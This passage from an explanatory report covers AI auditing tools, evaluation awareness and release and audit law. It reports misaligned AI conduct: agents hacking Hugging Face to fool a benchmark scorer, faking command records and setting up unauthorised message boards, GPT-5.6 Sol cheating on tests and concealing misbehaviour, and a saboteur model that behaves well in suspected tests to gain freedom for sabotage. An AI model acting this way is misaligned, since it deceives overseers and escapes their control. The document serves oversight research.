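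The success rates are generous because one right guess in ten counted as a success. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench also provides no estimate of how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

The models' training affected the results as much as the tools did. Averaged across the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time against the easiest group of models and 22.2% against the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Against the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group real models resemble most. Text completion with a helper worked best on models that had learned from documents, probably because the tool resembles their training, so it may be less useful on other models.

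### Why a good tool may not help

A tool can produce good evidence without making the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent never used the tool, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper.

Other tools distracted the agents. Petri's standard situations mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries often pursued ideas such as self-preservation. They questioned the model directly about a third as often as agents without the summaries. As a result, they found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, while agents with ordinary chat found it in 60.

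Agents also failed to get from a clue to the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely produced the answers the tests expected. A tool for reading the model's internal activity found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check for this kind of cheating. An experienced programmer might have known what to try, but AuditBench did not include human auditors. More capable agents may also narrow the gap, since Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's models.

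### Turning experts' standards into a software judge

Automated judges like Petri's need written instructions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose a way to get these instructions from experts. Most of these researchers work for Forum AI, which builds such judges. They first tried the method on AI answers about the news.

The team began by interviewing senior experts about real AI answers, asking which cues mattered and what would have changed their verdicts. They turned the recurring patterns into written standards with rating scales. Other experts then applied the standards to a set of answers, and the team revised the wording where these experts still disagreed. A senior expert settled the remaining disputes so that each answer had one agreed label. The team then adjusted an automated judge until it reproduced the experts' labels, and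 tested the judge on answers they had held back.

| Task | Agreement between two experts | Judge against agreed labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a slanted answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

In the first column of figures, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of cases in each category that it finds. The two columns use different scales, so the table does not show that the judge is better than the experts. The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the team's minimum of 0.67.

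The researchers also had two AI coding agents write their own standards for source quality without expert help. The expert-guided judge's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the two unguided agents. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of the experts' reasoning, because the experts' own categories defined a bad source and the unguided agents never saw any expert labels. A fairer comparison would have given an agent the labels but not the written standards. The expert-guided judge was much weaker at ranking whole answers by the quality of their sourcing, where its correlation with the experts was only 0.37.

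High agreement does not show that the experts are right. If a respected think tank invents its data and every expert trusts it, the experts and the judge will agree perfectly and all be wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that an equally qualified panel might set different standards, and that forcing one label on each answer hides real doubt.

The team kept revising its standards until different people could apply them consistently, so the method also favours what experts can put into words and may lose some of their tacit knowledge. That loss would not show up in the agreement figures, because the experts who supplied the labels followed the same written standards.

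### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the trial by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee in a simulated conversation pressed one of the saboteur models to release another AI system without authorisation. The model's written reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, so anyone who scored only its actions would have given it full marks.

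Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model they examined could tell tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a "realism win rate" to measure how easily someone could tell Petri's transcripts from real ones. The rate was 4.6% in audits that looked for cheating on coding tasks. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised it to 32.8%. If the rate is the share of comparisons in which the audit looks more real, as its name suggests, 50% would mean that the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable.

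The models cheated about as often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring, but the result covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and the improved transcripts were still fairly easy to recognise.

Evaluation awareness can make a clean score much less informative. A model that fails on a share *p* of ordinary prompts, but recognises a share *q* of test prompts and always behaves well on those, will fail on only *p*(1 − *q*) of the test prompts. In Kaur's 138-prompt example, the model with a 1% harm rate has about a 25% chance of a clean result, which would rise to 87% if it recognised 90% of the prompts as tests. A longer test can compensate, unless the model recognises every prompt.

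Human auditors face the same problem because they also use invented files and staged situations. A model that recognises these can behave well for a person as easily as for software. An auditor who reads the model's reasoning may detect this, as in the saboteur's case, but only if the model writes there that the situation may be a test.

### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

Investigators can study what models have already done instead of staging a test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning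 and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had at first reported that they wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, for any task, so they had little need of stolen answers. But they inferred from the paper describing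 the benchmark that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, a check OpenAI had never implemented.

These agents knew that they were taking a test, and this seems to have made their behaviour worse.

The evidence of the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, which may not fully explain what they did. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, lists less common reasons, including a search for solutions to particular tasks, in a summary with the same title as the report. But the agents' actions fit the main explanation. They built "tripwires" to send back information about the scorer, and some sacrificed their own tasks to set them off.

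Three people could not have read all this material in six days, so they had AI agents search and sort it, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. For example, software based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command, but it missed a case that the investigators knew about. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol had also carried out roughly 5% of the activity under investigation.

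The results also depended on how the investigators defined their categories. The software found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

### The case against relying on auditors

The Hugging Face inquiry depended heavily on OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, which ended on 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, although METR had itself called for inquiries into how such motives arise from training.

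The investigators also had limited access. They could not question the model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype never intended for release. They did not see that report before it came out. But OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied much more data after they pointed out gaps.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, nothing removed was important to the conclusions. It took no fee, but it relies on companies' goodwill for future access. It admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,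 reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit outsiders' access to a model, because someone could steal its weights. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, calls for secure facilities where outsiders could test models thoroughly without that risk. The auditing game suggests that an audit's success may depend on such access.

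Few people can audit AI models, and Anthropic worries that human auditors without software will not keep up as developers release more models. With software, one person can cover thousands of transcripts, but then reads only what the software selects and may miss whatever it overlooks.

The accuracy of auditors remains largely untested. The evidence for human success comes mainly from three teams in one game and one researcher in another. Anthropic's staff were involved in both games and in AuditBench, so much of the evidence comes from a developer that uses these methods on its own models. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because the extra training that plants them can leave traces in the model. The saboteur trial included only two benign models, too few to estimate how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. People who act on audits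 need that rate too, because an auditor could catch every saboteur simply by flagging every model.

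## AI release decisions and AI law: where a score decides and where a person does

Benchmark suites and auditors supply evidence about AI models, but someone still has to decide which developers must take special precautions and which models are fit to release. Legislators have mostly based the first decision on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers use judgement to decide whether to release a model, even when they have many test scores. The audit laws that American states passed in 2026 mostly let developers and auditors choose the measures.

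### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ individual additions and multiplications. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

American states set the line ten times higher. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that these thresholds closely follow earlier laws in New York and California. California's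 governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025.

A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. For most language models the number is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces, or tokens, it is trained on. Each parameter takes about two operations per token to produce a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it.

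| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU line? | Above the Illinois line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Legislators chose training computation because it is easy to count and, among models built by similar methods, those trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A benchmark score is available only after training and depends on who wrote the questions. Computation also leaves traces in hardware records and electricity bills, so a developer would find it harder to understate computation than a test score.

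But computation is only an indirect indicator of danger, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A badly trained model can be large and harmless, but it matters more when a threshold misses a dangerous model. If better methods halve the computation needed each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years with 10²⁵, which is not above the European threshold. The thresholds also ignore computation after training, although some models give much better answers when they work on a question for longer.

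The revenue threshold roughly measures a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance. A company with revenues of $400 million could train the same model as a much larger one. In Illinois it would have to publish a short report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

Under the European law, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the European Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The definitions in the Illinois law give nobody this power. A developer in Illinois can therefore be more certain whether the law applies to it, but a small,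 dangerous model is more likely to escape regulation.

An American executive order of 2 June 2026 bases its threshold on capability instead. According to the text in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies were to create a classified process for benchmarking models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can choose to give the government access to a model above the threshold for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

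This threshold is more closely tied to the danger than a count of operations is, and keeping the test secret makes it harder to train a model for it. But because of that secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the test is any good. In September a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework for these reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government could do this without revealing the test questions.

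### Tests that inform a decision

A developer whose model crosses a computation threshold is responsible for assessing it, but crossing the threshold does not show whether the model is safe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to carry out the assessment. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the EU AI Act apply to developers either way.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer first defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and states which tiers it would accept. It must then test the model by several methods, which may include benchmarks, red-teaming and experiments on whether the model helps people perform a dangerous task. The code sets no pass mark for these tests. In most cases the developer must also bring in independent evaluators. It reports the results to the Commission's AI Office and explains why it thinks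 the remaining risk is acceptable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted narrower guidance on automated benchmarks, covering how to choose a benchmark that suits the question, run it and report the results. This guidance can make two laboratories' scores easier to compare, but it does not set how low a score must be for a model to be released.

Song and colleagues observe that developers and regulators often define risk thresholds through model evaluations. The researchers want more precise measurement partly because people have to leave large safety margins when measurements are uncertain. A developer that can measure a dangerous ability only to within a factor of ten must either stop well short of the level it fears or accept a good chance of passing that level without noticing.

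### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, and the uncertainty in the result was far larger than a factor of ten. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

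To find it, METR's researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it slipped code into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Sol's time horizon depended on how the researchers scored the attempts in which they caught it cheating.

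| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails one and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the researchers drop those attempts, and 90% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is below 40 hours under the first rule and above 40 hours under the other two. A high estimate depends most on the longest tasks, and there are few of them, so a handful of scoring decisions can change it substantially.

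Each treatment also has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating probably overstates it, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For Sol, dropping them also left no data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures a real skill, but a different one from writing the software the task asked for. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three treatments.

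METR did not call any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

This was a reasonable conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the figure from METR's usual scoring rule roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released months earlier. But the trend is weakest as evidence when a model departs from it, which is the case that would matter most, and the other scores came from the company that wanted to release the model. METR had to rely mostly on judgement for Sol, whereas for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,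 it had a usable estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which agreed with its judgement that the model was a low-risk step forward.

METR also drew a conclusion that it could not have reached from any score. It found the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them. If the company's monitoring caught these faults, it would probably catch worse ones. A later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them. A regulator who rewarded developers for reporting fewer incidents would encourage the hidden faults that METR fears.

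The evaluation was not fully independent either. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

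Developers have written their own thresholds, mostly in words. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No benchmark measures this directly. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A board committee can overrule them.

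Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 relied heavily on opinion. One of its thresholds was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. According to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this ability that the tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its staff, and none thought the model could become such a replacement within three months, even with better tools. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

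People who use a model every day have tacit knowledge of where it fails, but 16 people is a small sample. If one in six of the company's researchers had thought the threshold within reach, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The staff also had a stake in the company and knew how their answers would be used.

When the evidence is this thin, the outcome can depend on whether a developer must prove that a model is dangerous or that it is not, as two verdicts from 2026 show. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and on 1 September it declared Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began to release the model, with the full hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers.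 Anthropic had sounded less cautious in June, when it reported that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two thresholds concern different dangers, so the verdicts do not show which company is stricter.

A capability threshold can also miss the reason for concern. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated networks with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its instructions through software those targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test measures whether a model keeps to its task, and a model could be dangerous in this respect without being the most skilled hacker.

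Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Outsiders cannot readily check what "reliably" meant or how close the decision was. The decision was cautious and presumably expensive, which is some evidence that the company can put its internal judgement ahead of its commercial interest. Outsiders would have found a decision to release the model equally hard to challenge.

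### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of offshore oil platforms and nuclear sites have long asked for them, and researchers began to adapt them to advanced AI in the early 2020s. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see which evidence supports which claim.

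Suppose a developer's main claim is that releasing its model will not help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer might use benchmark scores and red-teamers' reports to argue that the model lacks the ability. If the model has the ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using it. The developer might claim that the model refuses nine in ten dangerous requests and that monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest. Then one request in a hundred gets through, provided the two safeguards fail independently. If the same disguise fools both, the figure could be close to one in ten.

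The numbers in this argument come from tests, but somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are independent and whether the developer has thought of every route to harm. A safety case puts those judgements in writing. METR's reasoning about Sol could also be written as a safety case, with the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The time-horizon figure would be one piece of evidence, marked as unreliable, and a reader could see how much the claim depended on the other two.

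A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe, but people can write one without honestly testing that claim. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although the aircraft type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that writes its own safety case shortly before a launch is under similar pressure, so the case needs a reviewer who has the skill to find its flaws and nothing to gain from the launch.

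### What the new audit laws measure

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's duties, which include writing and following a published safety framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, describes the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and names everyone who took part. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

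The Illinois General Assembly required audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but did not name any test for models. It also left each developer to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law firm Akerman points out that the state gains no power to say which models are good or bad, since audits examine whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

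A developer's framework might require extra safeguards if a model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that solves 79% would need none, and an auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The developer could raise the limit to 95% the following year, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics could object to what it published, but the auditor's report would not show that either limit was sensible. Power's complaint that hospital audits examined the paperwork around the care would apply here too.

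SB 813, one of two bills on auditors that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of officially designated auditors called independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing among them. An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by creating a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly. Some standards would have set a legal minimum and others a higher level of safety.

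The final law does not require developers to hire one of these auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments, but the law's practical effect may come mainly through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers may decide that an audit is worth paying for on that basis.

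The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must register first. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Auditors must always use "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", and they must rely on it where no such standards exist. They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid, and describe what they could not examine. These demands are sensible when there is no agreement yet on the right tests.

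The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord sets out four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet and agree on standards themselves.

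| Rule | Must a developer have an audit? | Who chooses the measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if large, from 2028 | The developer sets risk thresholds; the auditor chooses how to check compliance |
| California SB 813 | No | Auditors propose them when they apply for designation |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Auditors, following industry standards where these exist |
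| White House accord | Signatories promise one | The companies and their evaluators |

### Predictability and conflicts of interest

A developer planning a large training run can work out months ahead whether a computation threshold will apply. A regulator can check the calculation, and a court can enforce the threshold without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and fines that large are easier to justify when companies know in advance who has to comply. Letting officials use their own judgement makes the rules less predictable, but it allows them to regulate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

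Discretion is harder to justify when the person exercising it has a reason to be lenient. Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. California has similar rules, and AB 1405 also stops auditors from reviewing systems they helped build. But in both states the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports an awkward problem may lose the next contract without anyone breaking a rule. A state agency could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself, but none of the three state laws gives an agency that task.

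Illinois auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. To protect trade secrets and dangerous information, however, a developer can require auditors to read these materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding later, or for a second auditor to check the work. AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years.

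The accord has fewer protections of any kind. In *Schellman CEO*, a November opinion piece in Fortune whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from a requirement to use them, but the question is fair because the accord leaves the signatories to develop the standards evaluators will judge them by. An executive order issued the same day as the accord gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". If Congress or an agency later attaches duties to that definition, whoever writes it will have to choose between a quantity that developers can count in advance and a capability that someone has to judge.
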